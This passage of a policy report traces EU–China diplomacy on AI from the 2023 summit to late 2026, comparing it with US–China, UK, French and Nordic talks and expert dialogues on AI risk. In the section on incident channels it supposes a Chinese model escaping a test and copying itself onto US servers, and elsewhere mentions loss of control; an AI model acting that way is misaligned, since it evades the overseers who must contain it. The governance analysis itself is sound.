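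The two sides held separate news conferences at the end of the day. Wang Lutong, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for European affairs, spoke at the ministry, and the EU leaders spoke afterwards at the EU's office in Beijing, according to Daily Excelsior's *Post-summit news conferences highlight the divide between China and the EU*.

### Whether the two sides agreed to cooperate on AI

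There was no joint statement, so von der Leyen's "agreed" is one side's account of a conversation. The best source for Chinese confirmation is Wang's briefing, which listed the "important common understandings" the leaders had reached. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official version as *Head of the Department of European Affairs of the Foreign Ministry Gives an Interview* (2023). Wang's long list includes subjects as narrow as geographical indications, the protected names of regional foods, but not AI. CGTN's *Key takeaways from 24th China-EU Summit* (2023), which covers the same briefing, doesn't include AI either. The closest item is an agreement to hold another high-level digital dialogue "at an appropriate time".

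The EU's press release doesn't confirm it either. It says that leaders "agreed" to relaunch a dialogue on education, culture and other contacts between people in 2024, but it doesn't use that word about AI.

Still, von der Leyen probably didn't invent the agreement. According to the Chinese account of the morning meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI and the EU leaders hoped for it too. She could naturally have reported that as an agreement. Wang may have left the agreement out because it gave his department nothing to do. Most likely, Xi and von der Leyen both expressed interest, and neither side's officials recorded this as a commitment.

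Even taken at face value, the agreement on AI committed the two sides to little. They would "seek" to cooperate, but named no date or office. They would do so "at the global level", which suggests the UN and other large forums more than talks between Brussels and Beijing. In the same statement, von der Leyen described much more concrete cooperation on carbon markets. The EU had run its emissions trading system since 2005, China had later set up its own, and the two sides shared advice on which mistakes to avoid. They were now renewing the memorandum behind that work, whereas AI had no memorandum or comparable exchange between officials.

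The EU and China had also both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk five weeks earlier. Reaffirming it in a single sentence would have made this multilateral promise a bilateral one too, and China had already accepted the wording. None of the summit texts from either side mentions the declaration.

Later accounts often make the result sound firmer than it was. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued statement following the 24th EU-China Summit* describes the press release as a joint EU-China statement, although EEAS's *EU statement* (2023) correctly labels it as the EU's own. Larres goes further in *The 2023 EU-China Summit*, a Wilson Center article, writing that both sides agreed to cooperate on developing global rules and standards for AI. Von der Leyen used the phrase "global rules" in her opening remarks, but no Chinese account of the summit adopts it. The Diplomat's *China-EU Summit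 Reveals a Fundamental Disconnect* (2023) describes both sides as interested in cooperation on AI risks, which is closer to what China signed at Bletchley than to anything its ministry reported from the summit.

### Safety, competition and human rights

The European texts describe AI as a danger to manage, a market to keep fair and a threat to people's rights. These concerns are all legitimate, but addressing them requires different officials and different kinds of work.

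A European company that wanted to launch a chatbot in China would raise all of them. If the main worry were safety, specialists from both sides would check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and might compare their tests. Von der Leyen had outlined this kind of work at Bletchley.

To judge whether there was a "level playing field", trade officials would ask whether the Cyberspace Administration of China handled a European company's application as quickly and fairly as Baidu's. They could secure equal treatment without making any model safer, and pressure for faster approvals could even reduce testing.

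Human rights diplomats would object that China's rules force the company to censor political answers, or that the police might use its technology to watch Uyghurs. They would probably raise this in the separate EU–China human rights dialogue, which the EU expected to hold again in 2024. China would treat much of this criticism as interference in its internal affairs.

The wording of an official text affects which issues get attention. As in September, the EU's press release covered competition and human rights but contained no request to discuss dangerous models. Von der Leyen's comments on big risks and binding rules had more authority than Jourová's, but they were also spoken remarks that the official summary didn't repeat.

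To Beijing, unfair competition in AI means restricted access to chips and technology, which is why it condemned supply-chain barriers in the Initiative. The day before the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman told the EU that it could not reasonably expect to sell much more to China while strictly limiting high-tech exports, The Irish Times reported. Talks about a level playing field could therefore have quickly turned into talks about export controls.

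None of the summit texts mentions China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which had been in force for almost four months. Von der Leyen compared the AI Act, a draft law, with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of suggestions. The Interim Measures would have been a better comparison. She left them out just after calling for binding rules, which gave the impression that China had only principles.

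### How analysts judged the summit

Most analysts saw few results. CSIS found no major deliverables and contrasted the summit with Xi's November meeting with President Biden, which had produced an agreement on AI. Larres called the summit lukewarm but "no disaster". Ghiretti (2023), in *EU-China Summit*, thought both sides used language detached from reality, but considered it an achievement that the leaders met in person at all. Uznańska likewise saw the main value in keeping communication channels open.

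The German Marshall Fund's *Clear Message* gave the most favourable verdict. It judged the EU by whether it had put its complaints to Xi plainly and with one voice. By that standard the EU had succeeded, at least on trade, Russia and Taiwan. The EU had been less united on AI, which von der Leyen raised in both of her statements but Michel raised in neither of his. Przychodniak noted that cooperation on regulating AI was in both sides' interest, but ended by naming climate change as the only area where the EU and China might still work together.

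## What followed through official EU–China channels

The EU and China came out of their two 2023 meetings with a list of things to do together or for each other, some of them precise and some so loose that they hardly counted as promises. The table shows what had become of them by December 2026. It includes one row unrelated to technology, on a dialogue about education and culture, as a comparison, because leaders promised that dialogue at the same summit where they discussed AI.

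| Undertaking | Who reported it in 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work together on the safety of products sold online | The Commission | The two administrations signed a plan on 18 September 2023 | Strong for the signing, weak for the results |
| Resume the ICT Dialogue | The Commission | Officials almost certainly met on 29 February 2024 | Good for the date; nothing on the content |
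| Look for "concrete solutions" on industrial data | The Commission | A new mechanism began work in August 2024 and met again on 17 July 2025 | Strong, with accounts from both sides |
| Hold another High-level Digital Dialogue "at an appropriate time" | China's foreign ministry | There is no public record of a third session | Fairly strong |
| "Seek to cooperate" on AI at the global level | Von der Leyen | Both took part in UN talks, with no known joint EU–China effort | Strong for the UN talks |
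| Contribute to the UN's process on AI | Jourová, through ANSA | Both supported the UN's scientific panel | Strong |
| Strengthen exchanges and foster a fair digital environment | Xinhua | Too vague to check | None possible |
| Hold a dialogue on education and culture in 2024 | The EU | It met in Beijing in 2024 | Strong |

Officials generally followed through best on promises that came with a date, a signed text or a responsible office. The leaders had named a year for the education and culture dialogue, and officials kept to it. Commissioner Iliana Ivanova and State Councillor Shen Yiqin chaired the session, the first in person since 2017, according to India Education Diary's *EU-China conclude the 6th High-Level People-to-People Dialogue* (2024). For the next digital dialogue, China had offered only "an appropriate time", which set no deadline.

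The two promises about global work on AI were easy to keep. The EU and China could both support the UN panel without discussing it with each other, so that support is weak evidence about their bilateral relations.

### The ICT Dialogue after 2023

The best evidence that the ICT Dialogue resumed is one line in the Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2024) for a working party of national telecommunications officials. The Commission was due to brief them on 5 March 2024 about the "EU-China ICT Dialogue of 29 February". The Council's staff issued the agenda on 29 February, so it shows only that the Commission expected the dialogue to take place, though a cancellation at such short notice is unlikely.

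Neither side appears to have published an account of the meeting in English or Chinese, so we don't know who chaired it or whether AI was on the agenda.

This silence is unusual, because both organisers publicise similar meetings. On 23 February, six days before the ICT Dialogue, the Chinese industry ministry hosted an EU–China dialogue on industry. The ministry's newspaper, China Electronics News (2024), reported it on the front page and named both chairs. It listed the topics as cars, early warnings about critical raw materials, green industry, shipbuilding, small firms and smart manufacturing. On 20 February, the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, held an ICT dialogue with Japan. Two days later, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published *Outcomes of the 29th Japan-EU ICT Policy Dialogue* (2024). The most likely explanation is that the EU and Chinese officials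 updated each other and agreed on nothing they wanted to announce.

AI probably came up. Negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December, China's Interim Measures were half a year old, and AI is a normal subject for DG CONNECT's talks with other countries. It was on the agenda with Japan in March 2025. But an exchange of news about legislation would have added little to what Jourová had already told Zhang, and it wouldn't count as risk-focused follow-up. Neither side has said that the officials also discussed how to test models for help with weapons.

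On 5 March, the working party was also due to hear about the EU's contribution to the UN's advisory body on AI and to prepare for talks on a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. China had no part in negotiating that treaty. The EU was therefore active in AI diplomacy that spring, but mostly in larger forums.

There is no public record of another ICT Dialogue in 2025 or 2026. The European Commission and EEAS websites both call the dialogue "annual", but there was a three-year gap before 2023, so the word seems to describe how often officials would like to meet or used to meet.

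### No known third digital dialogue

The Commission's web page on its digital relations with Asia lists the meeting of 18 September 2023 as the latest High-level Digital Dialogue with China. The page has been updated since then, with entries for a meeting with Japan in May 2025 and a summit with India in January 2026. There is no known Chinese report of a third session either.

The High-level Digital Dialogue very probably has not met since Jourová's visit, a gap now slightly longer than the one between its first two sessions. The lack of any record of a later session is much stronger evidence than it is for the ICT Dialogue, where officials can meet without anyone outside noticing. Chinese state media routinely report a vice-premier's meetings with senior foreign visitors, and the Commission issued a same-day press release for each of the first two sessions.

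Meanwhile, the EU has expanded its digital talks with other countries. In June 2026, the Commission reported to ministers on the first year of its international digital strategy (Council of the European Union, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*, 2026). It described ministerial meetings with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada where topics included AI governance. It also reported cooperation on AI with India and Brazil, and new digital dialogues with Kenya and Morocco that include AI, but did not list China among the partners.

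That omission is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review covers a single year and was meant to show success with friendly governments. The Commission might have left out a difficult conversation with Beijing. Even so, the EU had a formal dialogue covering AI with Morocco before it had a third one with China.

### Industrial data and product safety

A complaint about industrial data at the September dialogue turned into regular official work. In August 2024 the EU and China launched a Cross-Border Data Flow Communication Mechanism to make it easier for European companies to send non-personal data out of China. According to the EU announcement, reproduced by Portugal Global, it is the first cooperation structure of its kind between the two sides and stems from the agreement between Jourová and Zhang and the economic dialogue a week later. Michel and von der Leyen had also raised the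 issue with Xi at the December summit.

Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and Sabine Weyand, the Commission's director-general for trade, chaired the second meeting in Brussels on 17 July 2025. They agreed to set up a working group on car industry data, according to SESEC, a European project on technical standards in China, which based its report on the Administration's notice.

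This promise was workable partly because companies could identify the exact problem, the vague term "important data". Banks, insurers, drug companies, carmakers and technology firms all needed to move data, so they had good reason to keep pressing. The restrictions were also hurting European investors' confidence in China, which gave Beijing a commercial reason to listen. It could help by explaining or easing its procedures without giving up the principle that the state controls sensitive data.

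The Cyberspace Administration's attendance also mattered. Zhang could receive a complaint about data exports, but the Cyberspace Administration applied the rules. With its officials present, European negotiators could ask those who handled applications what a carmaker had to submit. The mechanism closely resembles the "information link" that Jourová had promised to propose.

The results so far are modest. The Administration's notice called the progress positive, but at the EU–China summit a week later the EU still complained about "the lack of clarity regarding Chinese data security rules", according to EEAS's *25th EU-China summit* (2025). Twenty-two months after Jourová raised the matter, companies had a forum for their complaints and one industry was due to get a working group. This progress is a rough but useful comparison for AI because it concerned a practical problem that both sides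 wanted to reduce.

The Cyberspace Administration, which is not the Commission's usual partner in the ICT Dialogue, attended the July 2025 data meeting. So did the industry ministry and DG CONNECT, which includes the EU's AI Office. The main regulators of advanced AI on both sides therefore already have a channel through which they could meet. The published account covers only data, and there is no sign that anyone discussed dangerous models there.

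The product-safety plan had similar advantages from the start because it addressed a specific problem and each side had an office responsible for it. European consumers and honest manufacturers benefit when unsafe goods stay off the market.

It is harder to judge how well the plan has worked. The September 2023 texts show what the two administrations intended to do, but not how many warnings they later exchanged or workshops they ran. In July 2025, the EU listed the results of its cooperation with China and did not mention product safety. That doesn't prove much, because the list also left out the data-flow mechanism, which had met the week before. The plan is therefore good evidence that the EU and China could agree on practical safety work in 2023, but much weaker evidence that they carried it out.

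### What officials said about AI

In 2023 most of the comments about AI risk came from the EU, but by 2025 it had largely stopped mentioning AI in its public accounts of meetings with China. When the subject came up, it was usually because Chinese officials were offering cooperation, and they mostly presented AI as a business opportunity.

The Cyber Taskforce's agenda in March 2025 included digital cooperation and global governance. These topics could easily have covered AI, but Xinhua's *China offers opportunities for EU's digital development, says diplomat* (2025) does not mention AI. The Chinese delegation described China as an opportunity for the EU's digital development. Manon Le Blanc, the EU's coordinator for cyber issues, wanted the two sides to build trust and address challenges in cyberspace together.

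On 2 July 2025 the EU's foreign-policy chief, Kaja Kallas, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, for the 13th Strategic Dialogue. Neither the EEAS account nor the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the European Union Hold the 13th Round of High-level Strategic* (2025) mentions AI. Kallas and Wang discussed Ukraine, the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme, and Kallas also complained about trade and China's restrictions on rare-earth exports. Both sides took an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, so they were willing in principle to discuss catastrophic risks, but apparently not those from AI.

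The 25th EU–China summit followed in Beijing on 24 July. The EU's press release covers access to China's digital market, data rules and malicious cyber activity, but not AI, although von der Leyen had called for binding AI rules in the same city 19 months earlier. According to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2025), a consultancy newsletter, the Chinese side signalled that it was ready to cooperate more closely on AI. Without a matching statement from the EU, this was only an offer. The two sides were able to agree on a text when both wanted one, as they did that day with a joint press statement on climate change.

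Li Qiang and von der Leyen met again in New York in September 2025. CGTN's *Chinese premier urges joint actions with EU to advance bilateral cooperation* (2025), based on a Xinhua report, says von der Leyen hoped for new results on trade and investment, environmental protection and development aid. It does not mention AI.

Chinese interest in AI as a commercial subject was clearer at a technology fair in Lisbon that November. Zhu Guangyao, an official from the Chinese commerce ministry's department for trade in services, spoke at a China-themed event there. Caixin's *AI and Data Offer China, EU Space to Cooperate* (2025) reported that the officials, executives and academics who took part generally argued that digital services and AI could steady a relationship strained by disputes over goods. On this view, cooperation on AI is a way to protect trade and doesn't require discussing what the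 most powerful models might do.

The two sides' accounts differ most clearly on the trade talks of June 2026. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič and commerce minister Wang Wentao met in Brussels on 29 June and issued the *Joint press statement by Commissioner Šefčovič and Minister Wang* (European Commission, 2026). The statement sets up four lines of work, on balancing trade and investment, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization, and does not mention AI.

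Three days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong told reporters that the two sides would pursue closer cooperation on AI and the green transition, according to Xinhua's *China, EU to hold second meeting of trade, investment consultation mechanism* (2026). The joint text is the better guide to what both sides had accepted. He Yadong's remark concerned the growth of trade in new industries, not safety, and may reflect something the ministers discussed but did not write down. The two ministers met again in Beijing on 8 October, but China's commerce ministry gave few details, according to Chu and Yin's *China, EU ramp up engagement as trade chiefs meet in Beijing* (2026).

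The EU's national leaders held their first meeting devoted to AI strategy in Dublin on 13 November 2026, at an informal summit that China did not attend. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, was on the programme to discuss safety and cybersecurity, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). António Costa, who had succeeded Michel as President of the European Council, stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) does not report that he named China as a partner.

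Costa's remark could eventually matter for relations with China. In 2023 the national leaders did not list AI as a subject for cooperation with Beijing, and a decision in February could change that. But much of the discussion in Dublin was about competing through more investment, Europe's own computing centres and less dependence on foreign technology. Leaders who worry about depending on Chinese technology may still want to discuss safety with China, but they will probably be careful about which technical information they share.

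### Contacts below the level of ministers

Experts and advisory bodies have had more specific contact. In April 2024 the European Chamber of Commerce in China held a seminar on AI development in the EU and China with SESEC and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. According to SESEC's *The Digital Series Episode I*, two specialists from the academy's AI centre explained how AI was developing in China. SESEC also reported that executives from ETSI, a European telecoms standards body, visited the Chinese industry ministry to discuss its progress on 5G and 6G, AI and quantum technology. Meetings like these help engineers and companies understand each other's rules. But ETSI and the Chamber can't speak for the EU, and severe risks weren't the announced subject of either meeting.

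The EU–China Round Table in Hangzhou on 14 September 2026 came closest to addressing Jourová's concerns. The Round Table is a regular meeting between the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, and its Chinese counterpart. The two bodies set it up in 2007 after a decision by an EU–China summit, according to the EESC's *20th meeting of the EU-China Round Table*. AI was not a topic when they met in Madrid in June 2025. In Hangzhou, 37 representatives discussed "human-centred AI" alongside poverty and trade, according to 段 (2026), *第二十一次中欧圆桌会议在杭州召开*, a short Xinhua article in Chinese.

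Luka Bogdan, from the European committee's civil society group, warned that the consequences of AI getting out of control would be impossible to foresee and very hard to manage. Miao Wei, a member of a Chinese political advisory body, called for more research on safety risks and for countries to work together to make AI easier to control. Vasco De Mello, a Portuguese employers' representative, argued that no country could deal with cross-border risks alone. *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (王, 2026), a German-language article on a Chinese state website, reports these remarks.

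The rest of the reported discussion was mostly about society and work. Speakers wanted better social security for people who lose their jobs to AI, and suggested cooperation on robots, chips and technology for older people. Bogdan's own remedies were education, stronger protection for workers and people-centred policies, which would not stop a model from copying itself to another server. More importantly, the participants advise their governments but can't commit them, so the Round Table, despite its official origins, isn't the kind of government meeting that Jourová's proposal needed.

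None of these accounts mentions the EU's AI Office, though it may have had unannounced routine contact with Chinese regulators. It also has a reason to deal with Chinese companies, since the AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. The Commission could learn a good deal about the largest Chinese models from the notifications the Act requires, but it would be acting as a regulator, without any agreement with Beijing.

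### How far the two sides got on AI risk

By December 2026 there was no public record of official EU–China follow-up on severe AI risks, whether a shared statement, a dedicated meeting or continuing joint work.

The EU and China both endorsed strong language on AI at Bletchley, but they never repeated it in a bilateral text. They still agreed on joint texts about other subjects, including climate in 2025 and trade in 2026. He Yadong's promise of closer cooperation on AI was not equivalent to a joint statement, because it concerned trade and the EU did not publish a matching promise.

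The February 2024 ICT Dialogue is the most plausible candidate for a dedicated meeting. It involved the relevant officials, but nobody has published the agenda. Participants in the Hangzhou Round Table did discuss loss of control, but they were not government officials. The data-flow mechanism brought together officials responsible for AI, though only to discuss data.

As for joint work, nothing on AI compares with the signed plan on product safety or even the meetings on industrial data.

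Some levels of cooperation can be ruled out with more confidence than others. The ICT Dialogue shows that officials can meet and leave no more than a line in an agenda, so they may have discussed extreme risks privately. A shared statement would have had little purpose unless somebody published it. Continuing joint work would be difficult to hide for three years because it would occupy staff in several offices. If it rested on a written understanding, even a non-binding one, the Commission would also have needed the member states' approval, so 27 governments would have known about it.

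## AI talks China held with other governments, and meetings of European and Chinese experts

China discussed AI with the United States, Britain, France and the Nordic countries while it and the EU published nothing about joint work on AI risk. The table compares these talks using the same three levels as before: a shared statement on severe risks, an official meeting about those risks, and continuing joint work.

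| Talks | Date | Who led them | Published result on AI | Level reached on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–France, Paris | 6 May 2024 | Presidents | Joint declaration | Shared statement in form, but general about risk |
| US–China, Geneva | 14 May 2024 | Diplomats and White House officials | Separate accounts | Dedicated meeting |
| China–UK, Beijing | 20 May 2025 | Senior foreign ministry officials | Promise to stay in contact on AI governance | Dedicated meeting on AI, but China's account doesn't mention severe risks |
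| China–Nordic countries | 2–7 July 2026 | Foreign ministers | Promise of more dialogue | None |
| US–China, New York and Washington | 20–25 September 2026 | Treasury secretary and vice-premier, then presidents | Matching texts on a dialogue and an incident channel | Dedicated meeting, with joint work planned |

### The United States and China: from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for talks solely about AI. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks the previous November, three weeks before EU leaders went to Beijing. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one, which had officials from several agencies, including the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration.

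The Geneva talks were an official meeting dedicated to AI risk. Each government published its own account, and they issued no joint text. The White House reported an exchange on AI safety and risk management, and said it had raised China's misuse of AI. Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this. The shared statement is narrow, but it concerns one of the most dangerous possible uses of AI.

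*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses. Their argument implies that a government can gain from safety talks even if it doesn't trust the other side.

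US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the Americans and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) described the participants as economic officials, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the AI talks were part of wider consultations on trade. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

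The United States and China had already discussed AI in Geneva, although China's commerce ministry called the New York talks their first dialogue on the subject. The EU had discussed AI three years earlier with Zhang Guoqing, who holds the same rank as He Lifeng. However, the Americans brought a specific proposal to New York, and the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet within days.

The White House published the result of its talks with China late on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. Each announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. In 2023, by contrast, von der Leyen said that the EU and China had agreed to seek cooperation on AI, but no Chinese text used the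 same words.

The American and Chinese versions differ slightly in timing and terminology. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by" November, while China's State Council wrote "in" November. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The State Council's English text still uses "AI", as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

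Trump and Xi could agree on a warning channel without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to Euractiv's *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal“* (2026). On the day of his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". The channel was compatible with that because it did not restrict what American companies could build. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

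### How an incident channel might work

Journalists have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz points out that the two governments planning the channel have not said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other.

If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and copied itself onto servers in California, the company might need days to work out what happened. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to report, and whether to report it before they were sure. The Americans would want to know how to recognise the copies and shut them down. Some of that information could help a rival understand the model, or reveal weaknesses in the company's security.

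玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that Beijing had thought about such problems. Its writer spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to deal with specifics in November. The writer saw three realistic subjects for that round:

1. **Definitions.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
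2. **Reporting rules.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report.
3. **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions on AI, and more countries would have a say.

The first two subjects are very close to what Jourová called extreme risks. The commentary is good evidence of what people on the Chinese side were willing to discuss, but it doesn't show that Washington accepted the agenda. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust with China first if the federal government moved slowly.

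A channel of this kind helps only after something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the Chinese and US governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. This seems right, because a dangerous model could spread faster than officials can agree on a response.

Bessent had already suggested something similar on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Regular exchanges would be joint work on AI risk in the full sense. At Bletchley in 2023, von der Leyen had called for international testing procedures and a system of alerts, but the EU and China never announced plans for either.

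### What followed in November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

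The Chinese account does not confirm an agreement on military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That fits what Bessent reported, but it is a general principle, and Xinhua attributes it only to Xi. Xinhua also doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The military promise has the same weakness as von der Leyen's claim in 2023, since only one side described it as an agreement.

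It is also unclear whether officials held the AI round planned for November. On 8 October a journalist asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which had been in charge in Geneva, no longer was. On 24 November Abiri still described the round as scheduled for that month.

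The competition continued despite the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. While praising the agreement on human control, Bessent also complained about "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

By late November, the United States and China had held dedicated meetings on AI risk and published matching plans for joint work. There was no public evidence that the incident channel was operating or that the two countries had exchanged test methods. Even so, they had made much more progress than the EU and China had.

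### Britain and China

Britain held a more ordinary kind of AI dialogue with China in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones, who directs international science and technology at the British Foreign Office. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also names the other bodies that sent officials:

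- **China:** the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency, the science and industry ministries, and the Cyberspace Administration.
- **Britain:** the science and technology department, the Cabinet Office, the trade department and the embassy in Beijing.

This group was well suited to a technical conversation because the British science department includes the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. British officials and those from the Cyberspace Administration could have compared how they choose test questions or decide that a model has failed.

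China's foreign ministry describes the conversation differently, saying the delegations discussed AI's opportunities and challenges and their own policies, and supported further exchanges to help AI develop in a "sound, safe, and orderly" way. It says they also agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance, help implement the UN's Global Digital Compact and support developing countries. The account does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and gives no date for another round.

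Beijing usually emphasises these subjects, so the account is better evidence of China's priorities than of everything the two delegations discussed. British officials may have spent more time on dangerous models than the Chinese ministry chose to report. Judging by the published Chinese account, the meeting's format suited follow-up focused on risk, but severe risks were not a stated subject.

A similar EU–China meeting would have been a modest step, and both sides already had officials who could hold it. The Commission's AI Office could have met the Cyberspace Administration, with the industry ministry present, and published a paragraph about the meeting afterwards. China has put different departments in charge of different AI talks, so the EU would not have had to rely on its usual partner, the industry ministry.

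### France and the Nordic countries

Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in Paris on 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit. They supported safe and trustworthy AI, international cooperation through the UN, and the AI summit that France was planning for the following year. The EU and China have published no agreed text on AI, but France's example shows that a member state can agree one with China by itself.

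The declaration covered AI's risks in general terms and did not set up joint testing or incident reporting. It comes close to a shared statement on severe risks, but China had accepted stronger language at Bletchley six months earlier. Zhang Guoqing represented China at the French summit in February 2025, which von der Leyen also attended. The EU and China both endorsed the closing statement, but it was a multilateral text that dealt mostly with access to AI and its benefits for society.

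China reached a more limited agreement with Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited from 2 to 7 July 2026. The four countries and China agreed to strengthen dialogue on AI governance and explore rules for "collective governance", according to Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026), which relied on Mao Ning's briefing. Mao also said that the four countries appreciated China's principles for AI, including fairness and putting people first.

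The briefing is good evidence that China wanted European partners for its approach to AI governance. It is less reliable on what each Nordic government promised, because Mao was summarising four separate visits and spoke about business opportunities in the same answer. She did not name severe risks, a date for the dialogue or the officials who would run it, and unless the governments settle those details, they have agreed only to talk.

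The EU's rules on who represents it don't prevent member states such as France, Denmark, Sweden and Finland from discussing AI with Beijing. But none of the four can speak for the EU as a whole or decide how the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Their talks could still help prepare a common EU position if diplomats shared what they learned in Beijing with the other member states.

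In July 2026 China also launched a larger group of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving the technology to a few American companies, a different purpose from comparing tests for dangerous models.

### European and Chinese experts on AI and security

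European and Chinese scholars have discussed severe AI risks in more detail than the EU and China have in public. The most relevant example is the China–Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, which Jourová visited in 2023, runs it with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in armed conflicts.

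More than 30 scholars attended the fourth round of the China-Europe AI dialogue in Munich on 12 February 2025. *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Tsinghua University's CISS, describes three sessions. The first covered AI in war, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Discussing these topics is useful because the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI exclude military uses.

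The scholars then discussed confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make one side less likely to misread the other. Examples from other fields include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises. They considered such measures for the design, deployment and use of AI and for managing incidents, and discussed where to set common limits on risk. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel 19 months later, but there is no evidence that the Munich discussion influenced them.

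The last session was about AI safety. Xue Lan and Shen Weixing, both from Tsinghua, gave the main talks, and the group discussed how China and Europe could develop shared safety standards. The session was dedicated to a subject very close to Jourová's, but experts held it rather than officials. The only outcome CISS reported was an agreement to continue the dialogue and deepen cooperation.

Five of the six main speakers worked at Chinese universities, and the sixth, Nehal Bhuta, taught in Edinburgh, outside the EU. CISS named no EU officials among the speakers or moderators. Scholars can explain how their governments think and try out ideas that would be awkward for a diplomat to propose, but they can't promise that a government will report an incident or that a company will open its models to outside testers.

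Governments hear these ideas more directly when serving officials take part in the talks. In November 2025 Wang Lei, the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, opened the China–Europe Cyber Dialogue, a meeting of experts organised by a Chinese institute of international relations and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. In *Opening Remarks by Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs*, Wang (2025) called the EU a partner and noted that neither side was the world's leading digital power. But he also accused the EU of "megaphone diplomacy", meaning public criticism of China over cyber issues, and of discriminating against China in the name of security.

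Wang did not mention AI in the speech, but one interest Wang named, protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure, could lead to the subject. An official at such a meeting could take a proposal on AI-assisted attacks back to the ministry, but would need a government decision before acting on it.

### The Hangzhou round table and meetings on standards

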